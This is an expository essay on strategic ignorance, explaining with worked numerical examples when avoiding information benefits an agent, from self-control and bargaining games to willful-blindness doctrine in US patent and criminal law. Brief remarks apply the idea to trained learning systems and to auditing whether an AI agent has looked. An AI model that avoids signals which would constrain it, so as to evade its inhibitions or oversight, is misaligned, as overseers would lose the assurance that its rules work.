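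### Keeping up one's nerve

Time inconsistency can also make people avoid signals that would stop them. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole consider someone who is unsure of her own ability and must later decide whether to put effort into a project. The effort comes before the reward, so her later self is inclined to give up too easily. Discouraging feedback is the constraining signal here, and quitting is the inhibiting response.

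Say the effort costs 6 and success brings 20, which the later self counts as 10. The later self works only if she puts the chance of success above 60%, while the earlier self wants her to work whenever it is above 30%. She is equally likely to be talented, in which case she is certain to succeed, or less talented, in which case her chances are lower. What feedback is worth to the earlier self depends on how much lower:

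| Chance of success if less talented | Overall chance without feedback | Without feedback, she | Value of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | gives up | +7 |
| 25% | 62.5% | works | +0.5 |
| 40% | 70% | works | −1 |
| 70% | 85% | works | 0 |

In the first row, she has too little confidence to start, so she can only gain from being assessed. In the second, feedback saves her from wasting effort on a project that isn't worth it. In the third, the project is worth attempting even without talent, but she would quit if she learned that she had none. In the last, she would work whatever she learned. Bénabou and Tirole describe the middle rows as a trade-off between the risk of overconfidence, which calls for more information, and the need to maintain confidence, which calls for less. Without time inconsistency, only the risk of overconfidence matters, and information is never harmful.

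They also prove that if one person prefers not to know her ability, so does anyone with higher self-confidence, which roughly means anyone whose beliefs, compared with hers, put progressively more weight on higher levels of ability. Confident people have more to lose from bad news, but they are also less likely to receive it, so they won't necessarily give up more to stay ignorant.

This model could explain self-handicapping, in which people damage their own performance so that they learn little from the result. Golman and colleagues describe a classic 1978 experiment by Berglas and Jones. Participants took a test, were told they had done well whatever their actual score, and then chose between a drug said to improve performance on a second test and one said to impair it. Those whose first test had consisted of insoluble questions, and who had reason to think their success was a fluke, chose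 the impairing drug significantly more often. The result is consistent with the model but doesn't rule out other explanations. As Bénabou and Tirole note, an excuse for failure also protects a person's image with others, and people handicap themselves more in public.

Kuehn and Wambach, in *Breakdown of Will and the Value of Information*, apply similar reasoning to people who turn down free genetic tests whose results nobody else would see. In their model, "will" means the strategies people devise against their own inconsistency. News of a serious illness may cause that will to break down, in which case the test can have negative value.

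### Hiding part of a signal

An agent can avoid an unwanted response by blocking only some signals. Suppose that the operator again bears the full loss of 20, and that a new lamp glows red for 20% of jobs, three-quarters of them faulty, and amber for another 20%, a quarter of them faulty. It stays dark for the rest, which are all sound. Her training makes her halt at either colour. Halting at red benefits her, since running those jobs is worth an average of −12.5 each, but running the amber jobs is worth an average of 2.5 each, so she would gain by blocking only the amber light.

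Running without looking gives her 4 and looking gives her 6, so she should look even though she disagrees with one of the responses it triggers. A filter that makes amber look dark would be better still, because she would then halt only at red and expect 6.5. Blackwell's theorem rules out such a gain from garbling a signal when the agent is free to choose its response, but not when the response is fixed.

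Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues (2022), in *Information Nudges and Self-Control*, look for the warning that a person with poor self-control would choose for himself. In their worked example, he decides twice whether to consume something that gives him a payoff of 1 at once and may bring a loss of 3 two periods later. He gives future payoffs half the weight of present ones. At the outset he prefers consuming both times to abstaining both times if the risk of harm is below one-half, but he will consume both times whenever he believes the risk is below two-thirds.

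Suppose his risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 100%. If he learns nothing, he puts it at 70% and abstains. If he learns the exact figure, he will consume even when it is 55% or 60%, and on average he ends up slightly worse off than if he had learned nothing. The best warning reveals only whether the risk is above 50%. When he hears that it is, he puts it at 75% and abstains, even if the true figure is 55%. When he hears that it isn't, he consumes and is better off for it.

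The warning works without deceiving him, because 75% really is the average risk above the cutoff. But the need for accuracy also limits what the warning can do. If his self-control were weaker, he would ignore a warning with such a low cutoff. The designer would then have to raise the cutoff, and some people would consume when they would have liked a warning. Mariotti and colleagues note that full information would be best for someone who could commit himself in advance.

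### When avoidance pays

In all these cases, one party decides whether information gets through and another acts on it. Jakobsen (2017), in *Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information*, presents a general model in which one decision maker ranks sources of information, knowing that a second, who may have different preferences or beliefs, will choose the act. The second can be a later self. A drilled response or a reflex can also fill the second party's role, though it doesn't choose anything.

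An agent sees a reason to avoid a signal only if it foresees how it would respond to it. A woman who wrongly believes that she will resist the treat tomorrow sees no harm in asking about it today. An operator who doesn't realise how thoroughly drill has shaped her likewise sees no harm in looking at the lamp. In a learning system such as the robot vacuum cleaner, training might take the place of foresight.

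The agent must also disagree with the response to the signal, and by enough to outweigh the signal's benefits. The example of the red and amber lamp shows that disagreeing with some of the responses isn't sufficient.

The agent has to control whether it sees the signal, though sometimes only for a while. Golman and colleagues give an example from Wakker of a gambler who wants to bet on his baseball team to win both of its games that day. He suspects that if the team wins the first, he will lose the nerve to stake his winnings on the second. So he doesn't watch the first game until it is too late to change the bet, after which he can safely find out the score.

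Controlling what one knows about oneself is less useful once the news has arrived. Bénabou and Tirole also model people who try to forget bad news about themselves, for instance by dwelling on praise or avoiding reminders. A person who knows she does this can't take an absence of bad memories at face value. She may have received a bad report and forgotten it, so her good news encourages her less. Habitual forgetting can therefore leave her worse off than honesty would. Declining a report unread doesn't have this drawback, because she decides before she knows the contents and so can't infer anything about them from her decision.

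Finally, looking away must be better than getting rid of the response. An operator who broke the habit of halting could look at the lamp and do as she pleased, which by Good's theorem is at least as good as running without looking. So she should cover the lamp only if the extra effort of breaking the habit exceeds what the lamp would be worth to her without it. When a fault means a loss of 2, the lamp would be worth nothing without the habit, so she should choose whichever remedy takes less effort. If the lamp were useful for other decisions, she would have a stronger reason to work on the habit. Looking away is often much easier for people, who can leave an envelope unopened but can't stop being impatient just by deciding to.

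### Does endorsing the inhibition remove the motive?

Even an agent that endorses its own inhibitions can gain by looking away, because it can endorse a rule, and obey it without fail, while its goals remain indifferent to the harm the rule is there to prevent. It gains nothing by looking away if endorsement means that the triggered response is the one its goals would choose anyway. The loss in the square brackets is then zero after every reading, and looking is worth what it is in Good's theorem.

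*Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (Rabin, 1995) compares two agents who can each do something they would enjoy but that may harm others. Suppose the enjoyment is worth 0.5 and the harm, if it occurs, is 1. The first agent has moral preferences, so she subtracts the expected harm from her enjoyment. The second wants only the enjoyment but has a moral constraint that stops her from acting if the probability of harm is above 50%. Given the same belief about the risk, they behave identically, acting if the probability is 50% or less and refraining if it is higher.

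The two agents respond differently to free information. Suppose the act has a 40% risk of doing harm, and they can find out for certain whether it would. Without the information, the agent with moral preferences gets 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. With it, she goes ahead only in the harmless 60% of cases and gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so she wants to know. The agent with the constraint also gets 0.3 if she finds out, but she gets 0.5 if she doesn't, because her constraint permits her to act at a 40% risk. She would therefore give up as much as 0.2 to stay ignorant.

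She would still seek some information. If the risk started at 70%, she would look for evidence that had a good chance of lowering it to exactly 50%. With the most favourable evidence of this kind, she would act 60% of the time, and half of those acts would do harm. The agent with moral preferences would find out the truth, act 30% of the time and cause no harm. Rabin proves that, whatever the information costs, the agent with the constraint is at least as likely to cause harm as the agent with moral preferences.

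So perfect obedience to a known signal is poor evidence that an agent will keep itself informed. These two agents behave the same way when the risks are plain. Rabin's model suggests testing them by comparing what each does when information is merely available with what it does when it can't avoid the information. Forcing an agent with moral preferences to learn something it could easily have looked up should make little difference, but it may change what an agent with a constraint does. Rabin also suggests getting people to think through moral questions before they know where their own interests lie, when they don't yet have a reason to avoid information.

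Extending the rule answers the objection. Rabin shows that the agent will behave just like someone with moral preferences if it also holds itself to gathering as much information as that person would, and disapproves of evading this duty as much as of doing harm. He doubts that people hold themselves to this standard consistently. He is uncomfortable with the idea that they knowingly avoid information so as to feel justified, and thinks, based on psychological research, that they manage not to notice what they are doing. The contrast between his two agents depends on this assumption, because it disappears if the agent with the constraint is fully aware of avoiding information and disapproves of doing so.

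Even an agent that cares fully about the harm may want to look away if it disagrees about the facts. Suppose the operator has her original lamp and bears the full loss of 20, but is convinced that only 5% of jobs are faulty. She then believes that most lit lamps are false alarms. She expects 8.5 from running blind and about 7.1 from halting whenever the lamp is lit, so she covers it. She would do the same at any estimate below one in nine. If the true rate is 20%, she gets an average of 4 with the lamp covered, when she would have got 6 with it in view.

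## When does not knowing pay because of how others respond?

Perceiving a signal can leave an agent worse off, even if the agent would respond to it exactly as its goals require, because other people may act differently once they know the agent has perceived it. Good's theorem does not account for such reactions.

### Threats that never arrive

A threat has to reach its victim before it can work. Thomas Schelling points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and that a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't contact friends or relatives. He suggests a "perhaps impractical" law that would confine all those friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. But being out of reach doesn't help if the sender has already bound himself to carry out the threat.

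The person making the threat must also know that it won't get through. Otherwise he may make it, get no response, and have to carry it out, which hurts both sides. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) applies this to soldiers sent to put down a riot. They should avoid eye contact and not blush at the jeers, so the crowd can see that its messages aren't getting through.

He also describes a motorist at a busy junction where a policeman is directing traffic. If the motorist evidently sees the policeman's directions and ignores them, the policeman has to give him a ticket. If he avoids looking and takes a right of way he doesn't deserve, the policeman may think him merely stupid and has little reason to ticket him. Children also avoid a parent's warning glance, because a parent who knows that the child saw it is obliged to punish disobedience.

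### Two drivers and a narrow bridge

A driver can also gain an advantage over another by not looking. In the game of chicken, each driver wants the other to give way, but would rather give way than crash. Suppose Ann and Ben approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each cell gives Ann's payoff first, then Ben's.

| | Ben drives on | Ben stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ann drives on | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
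| Ann stops | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If Ben decides first and Ann sees his choice, she will stop if he drives on and drive on if he stops. He can work this out, so he drives on and gets 3, while she gets 1.

Now suppose Ann is already heading for the bridge with a blind over her windscreen, and Ben can see the blind. Her car will keep going whatever he does, so he stops and she gets 3. Being unable to see him is worth 2 to her. In Schelling's version, the driver speeds up until he can't stop. Ribbonfarm's *Cooperative Ignorance* describes a blackened windshield as the informational counterpart of the classic trick of throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

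The blind lets Ann cross the bridge first only because Ben expects her car to keep moving. If she had yet to choose, each driver would decide without knowing the other's decision. There would then be three equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither driver would gain by changing only their own. In one, Ann goes first and gets 3. In another, Ben goes first and Ann gets 1. In the third, each drives on with a probability of one in twelve, and Ann gets about 1.9 on average. Without the car's momentum, the blind would take away Ben's advantage of moving first but wouldn't guarantee Ann the right of way.

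Ben also has to know about the blind. If Ann looks away in secret, he will drive on, expecting her to stop, and she will get −10 instead of 1. But he doesn't need to be certain. If he puts the probability that she can't see at s, he expects 3(1 − s) − 10s from driving on and 1 from stopping, so he will stop if s is above 2/13, or about 15%. If a crash gave each of them −1 instead of −10, s would have to be above 50%.

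Finally, it must be hard for Ann to reverse her decision not to look. Suppose the blind has a hole in it. If Ben stops, she gets 3 whether or not she peeps, and if he drives on, peeping saves her from a crash. Ben will therefore expect her to peep and will ignore the blind.

The tactic is dangerous if both drivers can use it. If both cover their windscreens with blinds, neither can see the other to give way, and they will collide in the middle of the bridge. Schelling describes a similar problem for people who bargain by post, when each is bound by an offer as soon as he signs it. Their letters may cross and leave them committed to incompatible prices.

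### Knowing and being known to know

In 1990, Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir studied the value of information in strategic conflicts. A guessing game in the spirit of their work separates the effect of knowing something from the effect of others knowing that you know it. A card lies face down and is equally likely to be red or black. Carol names a colour aloud, and then Dan names one. If they name the same colour, each gets 2; otherwise, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

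If Dan knows that Carol hasn't seen the card, he will name the other colour, since an even chance of 6 is better than a certain 2. Each of them then expects 3. If he knows that she has seen it, he will copy her, and each will get 2. But if she has looked without his knowledge, he will still name the other colour and she will get 6. Carol does best if she looks in secret, but if Dan will find out, she does better not to look.

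Information can't harm players this way when their interests coincide closely enough. Bruno Bassan, Olivier Gossner, Marco Scarsini and Shmuel Zamir proved in 2003 that if fuller information allows an outcome that is best for every player at once, that outcome is an equilibrium. No equilibrium with less information then gives any player more. Two friends trying to find each other in a strange town, for example, can both safely look at a map. The guessing game has no such outcome, because only one player can win the 6.

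### Ignorance in bargaining

In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but sends an agent with authority to offer only $16,000. The directors who could raise the limit can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale, because nobody who could agree to more will hear her arguments. A firm that hands the debts it is owed to a collection agency likewise makes itself unavailable to debtors who want to plead with it.

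A seller can also gain from not knowing the quality of what she is selling. Suppose a woman owns a violin that has a 70% chance of being genuine. A genuine one is worth 200 to buyers and 180 to her, and a copy is worth 100 to buyers and 80 to her. If buyers know that she has never had it examined, they will pay 170, its average value to them, and she will sell because its average value to her is 150.

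Now suppose everyone knows that she has had the violin examined, but she can't prove what the expert told her. She would sell a genuine violin only for 180 or more, and buyers won't pay that much for one with a 30% chance of being a copy. If she is willing to sell for less, they conclude that it is a copy and offer 100. She therefore keeps the violin if it is genuine and sells it if it isn't, which is worth 0.7 × 180 + 0.3 × 100 = 156 to her on average. Even though the examination was free, this is 14 less than she would have got without it. If she could prove the result, she would get either 200 or 100, which is 170 on average, and the examination would not leave her worse off.

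*Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) surveys earlier research on cases like these. In one line of work, a supplier must invest in equipment that is useful to only one customer. He may hold back for fear that the customer will learn how cheaply he can now produce and force the price down. If the customer has the stronger bargaining position, she may be able to encourage the investment by publicly giving up access to the supplier's private information. In another model, an expert stays partly ignorant of which option he would prefer, so that his advice is more credible to the person who decides.

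### When someone else designs the information

Economists who study information design ask what a designer should tell each of several people to influence what they do. The standard theory assumes that they all look at what the designer sends them. Taneva and Wiseman add an earlier stage, in which each person publicly and irrevocably decides whether to look.

In their main example, a government agency wants internet connectivity but lacks the expertise to know which of two solutions it needs. It can publish a report on its operations that would let bidders identify the right one. A small firm can invest in one of the solutions before the auction, which lets it bid low, or not invest and bid high. A large firm won't invest in a special solution for one client, so it decides only whether to bid high or low. Each cell gives the small firm's payoff and then the large firm's.

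| Small firm | Large firm bids high | Large firm bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in the right solution | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Does not invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invests in the wrong solution | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

The agency gets 1 if the small firm invests in the right solution and the large firm bids low, and otherwise gets nothing.

If both firms read the report, the small firm will invest in the right solution, because investing earns it 1 more than not investing, whatever its rival bids. The large firm expects this and bids low, so both firms and the agency each get 1.

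If the small firm doesn't read the report, any investment it makes has an even chance of being the wrong one. Investing then yields 1.5 on average if the large firm bids high and −0.5 if it bids low, while not investing yields 2 and 0. The small firm therefore won't invest, and if the large firm knows that the small firm hasn't read the report, it will bid high. Both firms then get 2, and the agency gets nothing. The small firm can show that it hasn't read the report by submitting its bid before the report comes out or immediately afterwards. Its word alone wouldn't be enough, because it could read the report in secret, invest in the right solution and get 3.

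Taneva and Wiseman conclude that a designer must satisfy "Look constraints". These require that each player expect to do at least as well by looking as by publicly refusing, given how the others would respond to a refusal. The designer can meet a constraint by raising the player's expected payoff from looking or by lowering the expected payoff from refusing.

In the procurement example, the agency can't make a refusal pay less. Whatever it tells the large firm, a small firm that hasn't looked won't invest, and the large firm's best reply is to bid high. But the agency can make looking pay more by replacing the report with private messages that sometimes leave one or both firms in the dark:

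| Chance | Message to small firm | Message to large firm | Small firm gets | Large firm gets | Agency gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | The right solution | "Your rival knows" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | The right solution | Blank | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | Blank | Blank | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A large firm that gets a blank message thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival knows the answer. Bidding high and bidding low then give it the same expected payoff, two-thirds, so it is willing to bid high. The small firm averages 2 if it looks, the same as if it refuses, and the agency averages 0.4, compared with 0 under the full report. These percentages leave both firms indifferent, but the agency could give each a definite reason to look by changing them slightly, to 38%, 41% and 21%.

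To discourage players from refusing to look at their messages, the designer can give the other players information that would lead them to act against anyone who refuses. In Taneva and Wiseman's model, each message can therefore contain a list of recommended actions, one for each combination of players who might have looked. But the others have this information even when nobody refuses, and it may make them unwilling to do what the designer wants.

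Sometimes a player will act against another player who refuses a signal only if he doesn't know the state of the world. The designer may then do better by sending the information meant for him to the player who might refuse, so that she can pass it on. If she refuses to look, he stays uninformed and willing to act against her. This works only if she has a reason to pass the information on and he has a reason to listen.

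Letting players refuse information can make all of them worse off, even if the designer who chooses the information only wants to maximise their payoffs. One player may be able to gain by publicly ignoring the information that would serve them all best. The designer then has to change what the players learn to remove that temptation, and the result can be worse for everyone, including the player who would have refused.

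These results describe what could happen if the designer sends messages only once and the players settle on whichever equilibrium suits the designer best. Taneva and Wiseman think that US Forest Service timber auctions broadly match their model. The Service can let different bidders inspect different parts of a tract. Large companies employ their own inspectors, so another inspection costs them nothing extra, though any bidder can still decline to inspect.

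### Ignorance that earns trust

Ann's blind helps her at Ben's expense. Ignorance can also help the other party, by assuring him that the ignorant person won't pick and choose when to let him down. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of asking colleagues to proofread a paper. We are impressed by those who agree at once and suspicious of those who first ask how long it is.

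The model is a repeated game between two partners. In each round, one player receives an envelope with the size of her temptation to let her partner down written inside. She decides whether to look, and then whether to cooperate. Her partner sees both choices and either ends the relationship or continues it. If the partner continues, there is a fixed probability of another round.

Suppose she earns 1 each time she cooperates, and the probability of another round is 80%. A lasting relationship is worth 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 to her. Letting her partner down would earn her 2 in 70% of rounds and 10 in the rest. If she looks and finds a 10, she will take it and lose the relationship. If she doesn't look, letting him down is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 on average, which is less than 5, so she will cooperate.

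Her partner gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 3 when she doesn't. If she looked at the temptation and cooperated only when it was small, he would average 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 a round and would do better to leave, whereas he can keep a partner who never looks.

In general, cooperation without looking is an equilibrium if the relationship is worth at least as much as the average temptation, while cooperation with looking requires it to be worth at least as much as the largest temptation. When the value of the relationship lies between the two, as 5 lies between 4.4 and 10, cooperation is an equilibrium only without looking.

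The players don't have to understand any of this. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, starting from many random mixtures of strategies. Some populations came to cooperate without looking. In others, one side ended up always defecting and the other nearly always leaving, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. The simulations show that cooperation without looking can emerge from trial and error, but they don't show that it explains why people dislike calculating friends. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet at once than of someone who hesitated. That fits their model, but a person who hesitates may also seem less kind.

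*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) shows that not knowing can be beneficial even in a single encounter. Suppose a sender is deciding whether to hand a parcel to a courier, who may first look inside. Delivering it earns her 2. Stealing it earns her 4 if the contents are valuable and nothing if they are ordinary. The sender gains 1 from delivery, but he loses 9 if she steals valuable contents and 1 if she steals ordinary ones. If he keeps the parcel, both get nothing.

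What happens depends on how likely the contents are to be ordinary:

| Chance that the contents are ordinary | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | The sender keeps the parcel, since she would steal it even without looking |
| 50% to 90% | She doesn't look, and always delivers |
| 90% or more | She looks and steals valuable contents, and he uses her anyway |

At 80%, for instance, a courier who hasn't looked would expect to gain only 0.8 from stealing, so she delivers. A courier who has looked will steal the valuable parcels, and a sender who uses her will lose 1 on average. He therefore sends her away, and she loses the 2 she would have earned if she hadn't looked. Hilbe and colleagues note that cooperating without looking is more likely when the occasions that tempt one player most would also harm the other most.

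The courier decides only once whether to look, before she gets the parcel. If she could open it on the road, she would, and the sender would be wrong to trust her. A tamper-proof seal would therefore benefit her as well as the sender.

### What refusing to look gives away

Someone who refuses to look may be acting on a suspicion, even though she can't be reacting to what she would have seen. Observers can then infer what she suspects from her refusal. Taneva and Wiseman set this problem aside by giving their players no private information to reveal.

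Suppose a house is worth 200 to buyers if it is dry and 100 if it is damp. Half the owners have noticed nothing wrong and put the chance of damp at 10%. The other half have seen a stain and put it at 50%. Any owner can get a free survey that buyers will see. Whatever the result, a survey gives buyers something to haggle over, which lowers the price by 10, so every owner has some reason to avoid one.

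If no owner had a survey, buyers would pay 170, the average value of all the houses. But a confident owner expects 190 − 10 = 180 from a survey, so she gets one. Buyers then realise that the owners who refuse have seen stains, and offer them only 150. These worried owners still do better by refusing, because a survey would bring them 140 on average.

Because of this inference, the confident owners no longer gain from ignorance, but the worried ones still do. If surveys lowered prices by more than 20, even the confident owners would refuse, so a refusal would reveal nothing. In general, refusing is worthwhile as long as the agent would lose more by looking than by being grouped with everyone else who refuses.

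Some owners may already know that their houses are damp. They will always refuse a survey, since it would leave them with 90. If they make up more than a fifth of those who refuse, the price of an unsurveyed house falls below 140, and the owners who have only seen a stain start getting surveys. Only the owners who know of the damp still refuse, so buyers can treat a refusal as an admission. A court or an overseer could produce the same result sooner by penalising refusals.

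The small firm in the procurement example would have a similar problem if the report had leaked. Its rival might suspect that the firm refused to read the report because it already knew the contents. If the rival thought this more than two-thirds likely, it would bid low. A firm that really was ignorant would then get nothing by refusing, instead of the 1 it could have had by reading.

A bad impression can be an advantage. Ben may take Ann's blind as a sign that she is reckless, which gives him another reason to stop. Looking can also make a bad impression. Ribbonfarm notes that a married person would probably be offended to learn that their spouse had a profile on a dating site, because merely gathering that information suggests a lack of commitment.

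A refusal also reveals nothing if everyone has to refuse. Schelling points out that the secret ballot protects voters from intimidation only because secrecy is mandatory. If secrecy were optional, an employer could demand to see each vote and assume that anyone who refused had disobeyed him. A ban on surveys would likewise stop buyers from drawing conclusions about an owner who had no survey, and every house would sell for 170. The owners who have seen stains would gain 20 from the ban, and the confident owners would lose 10.

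## What happens when the law attaches duties to knowledge?

Some legal penalties apply only to people who knew a particular fact, and others are heavier for people who knew it. Anyone at risk of such a penalty has a reason not to find out. Even a firm with perfect self-control and no rival to outmanoeuvre can have this reason, because knowing the fact increases the penalty it faces for the same conduct.

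### Patents that engineers don't read

A firm that uses a patented invention without permission can owe damages even if it has never heard of the patent. Wolters Kluwer's *Willful Blindness and Enhanced Damages* explains that US judges can also increase those damages up to threefold, but only if the firm knew about the patent. After a 2016 Supreme Court ruling, *Halo v. Pulse*, made these increases depend on the infringer's actual state of mind, some organisations forbade their staff to review other people's patents. Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri had already concluded that "ignorance is bliss" for a potential infringer, in a passage quoted by Stanford Law School.

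Suppose a product has a 30% chance of infringing a certain patent. Ordinary damages would be $10 million, and a redesign that avoids the patent would cost $4 million. A firm that hasn't read the patent expects to pay $3 million in damages, so it sells the product as it is. If reading the patent leaves the firm just as unsure but exposes it to triple damages, its expected damages rise to $9 million, so it chooses the redesign, which costs $1 million more than it expected to pay without reading the patent.

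If reading settled whether the product infringes, the firm would redesign only in the 30% of cases where it does, at an average cost of $1.2 million. Reading would save the firm $1.8 million, despite the threat of triple damages. The threat discourages reading mainly when patents are hard to interpret.

The example exaggerates the danger, because knowing about a patent doesn't automatically triple the damages. In a 2021 case against Cisco, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, distinguished willful infringement from the conduct that justifies increased damages. According to Finnegan, willful infringement requires only deliberate or intentional infringement, while increased damages are for "wanton, malicious, and bad-faith behavior". IPWatchdog's *CAFC Clarifies Willful Infringement Standard* (2021) reports that the trial judge had doubled an award of $23.66 million and that the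 appeals court restored the increase. The rule was still in use in February 2026, when a ruling upheld increased damages against an electronics manufacturer, according to Mealey's *Willful Infringement, Enhanced Damages Affirmed In Current Converter Patent Fight* (2026).

Online platforms face a similar incentive. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects a hosting service from liability for users' illegal material as long as the service doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. US copyright law gives hosts comparable protection, and neither law imposes a general duty to monitor. Screening uploads might therefore give a host knowledge that exposes it to liability. The EU law reduces this problem in two ways. A host doesn't lose its protection merely by investigating in good faith, which makes screening less risky. A sufficiently clear notice from a user also counts as knowledge,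 so a host gains less by not screening.

### A hidden compartment, a rented house and a deep fryer

American courts have responded to this incentive mainly by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The leading case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A stranger in a Tijuana bar asked Jewell and a friend whether they wanted to buy marijuana, then offered them $100 to drive a car across the border. Jewell drove the car, which had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. The law punished only people who acted "knowingly", and Jewell said he hadn't known about the drug. But there was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had deliberately avoided finding out what was in it. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict if Jewell's ignorance came entirely from a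 conscious purpose to avoid the truth.

Nine of the 13 appeal judges upheld the conviction. They argued that deliberate ignorance would otherwise become a defence, and that drug traffickers "would make the most of it". They also held that deliberate ignorance and knowledge are equally culpable.

Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the dissent. He objected that the instruction didn't require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs. A child who brings home a gift-wrapped package from Mexico may intend not to learn what is inside, but is innocent unless aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. Kennedy also objected that the instruction didn't protect a defendant who actually believed there were no drugs, and that it treated ignorance as an alternative to the knowledge the statute required. He thought a court couldn't substitute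 one state of mind for another just because it found them equally blameworthy.

Courts have since adopted much of what he wanted. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction last updated in August 2026, requires both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance. It rules out conviction if the defendant actually believed otherwise or was merely careless. Prosecutors don't have to prove that she was seeking a defence. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) still describes deliberate ignorance as contrived "in order to have a defense". The difference could matter to someone who avoided the truth only because it would have stopped her.

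Avoidance also has to be more than a lack of curiosity. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), a gambler called Janis had rented out a house that a betting ring used to take bets by telephone. The government pointed out that the house was just off his route to work, so he could easily have driven past to check on it. Judge Richard Posner replied that failing to do so wasn't avoidance, though it would have been avoidance if the house had been on Janis's route and he had changed the route for fear of what he would see. Without such a requirement, juries might convict people of crimes that require knowledge when they had only been negligent. Posner added that a landlord who took a detour would show how much he wanted the gambling to succeed, since proof of it might force him to withdraw. The detour would therefore be evidence that the landlord recognised such proof as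 a signal that would constrain him.

The Supreme Court set out the current test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied all but the cosmetic features of a French company's deep fryer, using a model sold in Hong Kong that carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying, and he did not find the French company's patent. The Court could see no reason for Pentalpha to keep this from him except to be able to deny knowledge later.

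Under the test the US Supreme Court set in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a willfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately act to avoid learning it. This demands more than recklessness, which is knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have known about. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk, which the justices thought too weak. Only Justice Kennedy dissented.

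Failing to ask can still count as avoidance, as a Seventh Circuit case shows. *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (LAW.co, 2026) upheld a chiropractor's conviction for defrauding Medicare. Her practice stuck pain-relief devices on patients' ears and billed for them as surgical implants. It received about $6,500 for each device, which cost $500 or less. Six employees questioned the billing code. She asked the manufacturer, who referred her to a consultant working for his company, and the consultant approved the code.

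The court held that inquiries don't protect a defendant if they obviously won't produce real answers. An adviser who is likely to say yes whatever the truth is gives his client little new information. Musselman could have asked Medicare or an independent coding expert. As the owner, she also had a heightened obligation to investigate warnings. The judges admitted that the line between avoidance and indifference is thin, and the trial judge had called the instruction a close call.

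### Looking away before suspicion arises

The *Global-Tech* test requires a person to believe that a particular fact is probably true, so they can escape it by arranging early on never to form that belief.

In *VLSI Technology LLC v. Intel Corporation* (District of Delaware, 2020), VLSI alleged that Intel forbade its employees to read outsiders' patents, and that employees had admitted the purpose was to avoid triple damages. The judge held that these allegations weren't enough, because a general policy covering thousands of patents didn't imply that Intel believed it was probably infringing the two patents in question.

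A Texas judge had taken a different view in 2019, when Motiva Patents sued the electronics maker HTC. RPX reports that he thought having a policy of not reviewing patents, and taking steps to enforce it, could plausibly amount to willful blindness. Patent Progress (2019) objected that firms have no duty to search for patents, so deciding not to search is an omission rather than a deliberate act. Motiva soon dropped the case, so no jury considered the question. Wolters Kluwer surveyed such rulings in 2020 and pointed out that most decided only whether a lawsuit could proceed, and that neither the Supreme Court nor the Federal Circuit had said whether willful blindness could justify increased damages.

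A no-reading policy can weaken a firm's defense. A lawyer's opinion that a product doesn't infringe a patent can protect the firm from increased damages, but the firm can't ask for an opinion about a patent it has never identified.

### Which rule gives people a reason to look?

Suppose a firm can earn 8 by selling a batch of paint that has a 20% chance of being toxic. A toxic batch would do 50 worth of harm to customers. The firm can pay 1 for a test that shows for certain whether the batch is toxic. A firm that tests will sell only safe batches and earn 0.8 × 8 − 1 = 5.4 on average. A firm that sells without testing earns 8 but does 10 worth of harm on average.

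If courts can trace the harm and make a liable firm pay for all of it, the firm's average earnings under different rules are as follows:

| Rule | Sells without testing | Tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it knew | 8 | 5.4 |
| Willful blindness counts as knowledge | 8 | 5.4 |
| Fine of 4 for not testing | 4 | 5.4 |
| Negligence, if courts expect a test | −2 | 5.4 |
| Strict liability | −2 | 5.4 |

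The willful blindness rule makes no difference here, because a 20% chance isn't a high probability. If the risk were 80%, testing would earn the firm 0.6, while selling without a test would lose it 32 if a court saw the missing test as deliberate avoidance. The rule therefore gives people a reason to look only once they strongly suspect the truth. This narrowness is useful in criminal law because it limits the danger of punishing people for carelessness.

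A duty to inquire works at lower levels of suspicion. Any fine above 2.6 would make this firm test. But someone has to check that the test took place and was genuine, and Musselman's consultant shows how easily an inquiry can be a formality. Audits of whether an AI agent has looked face the same difficulty. A blanket duty also wastes money when the risk is small. If only 1% of batches were toxic, the average harm from an untested batch would be 0.5, less than the cost of the test.

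Under a negligence rule, a court can ask whether a reasonable firm would have tested, so it can require a test when the risk is 20% but not when it is 1%. To judge this correctly, the court must know what the test would have cost and what the firm could have learned from it. A firm that has privately discovered a better test may have no reason to use it if the court will never find out that the test exists.

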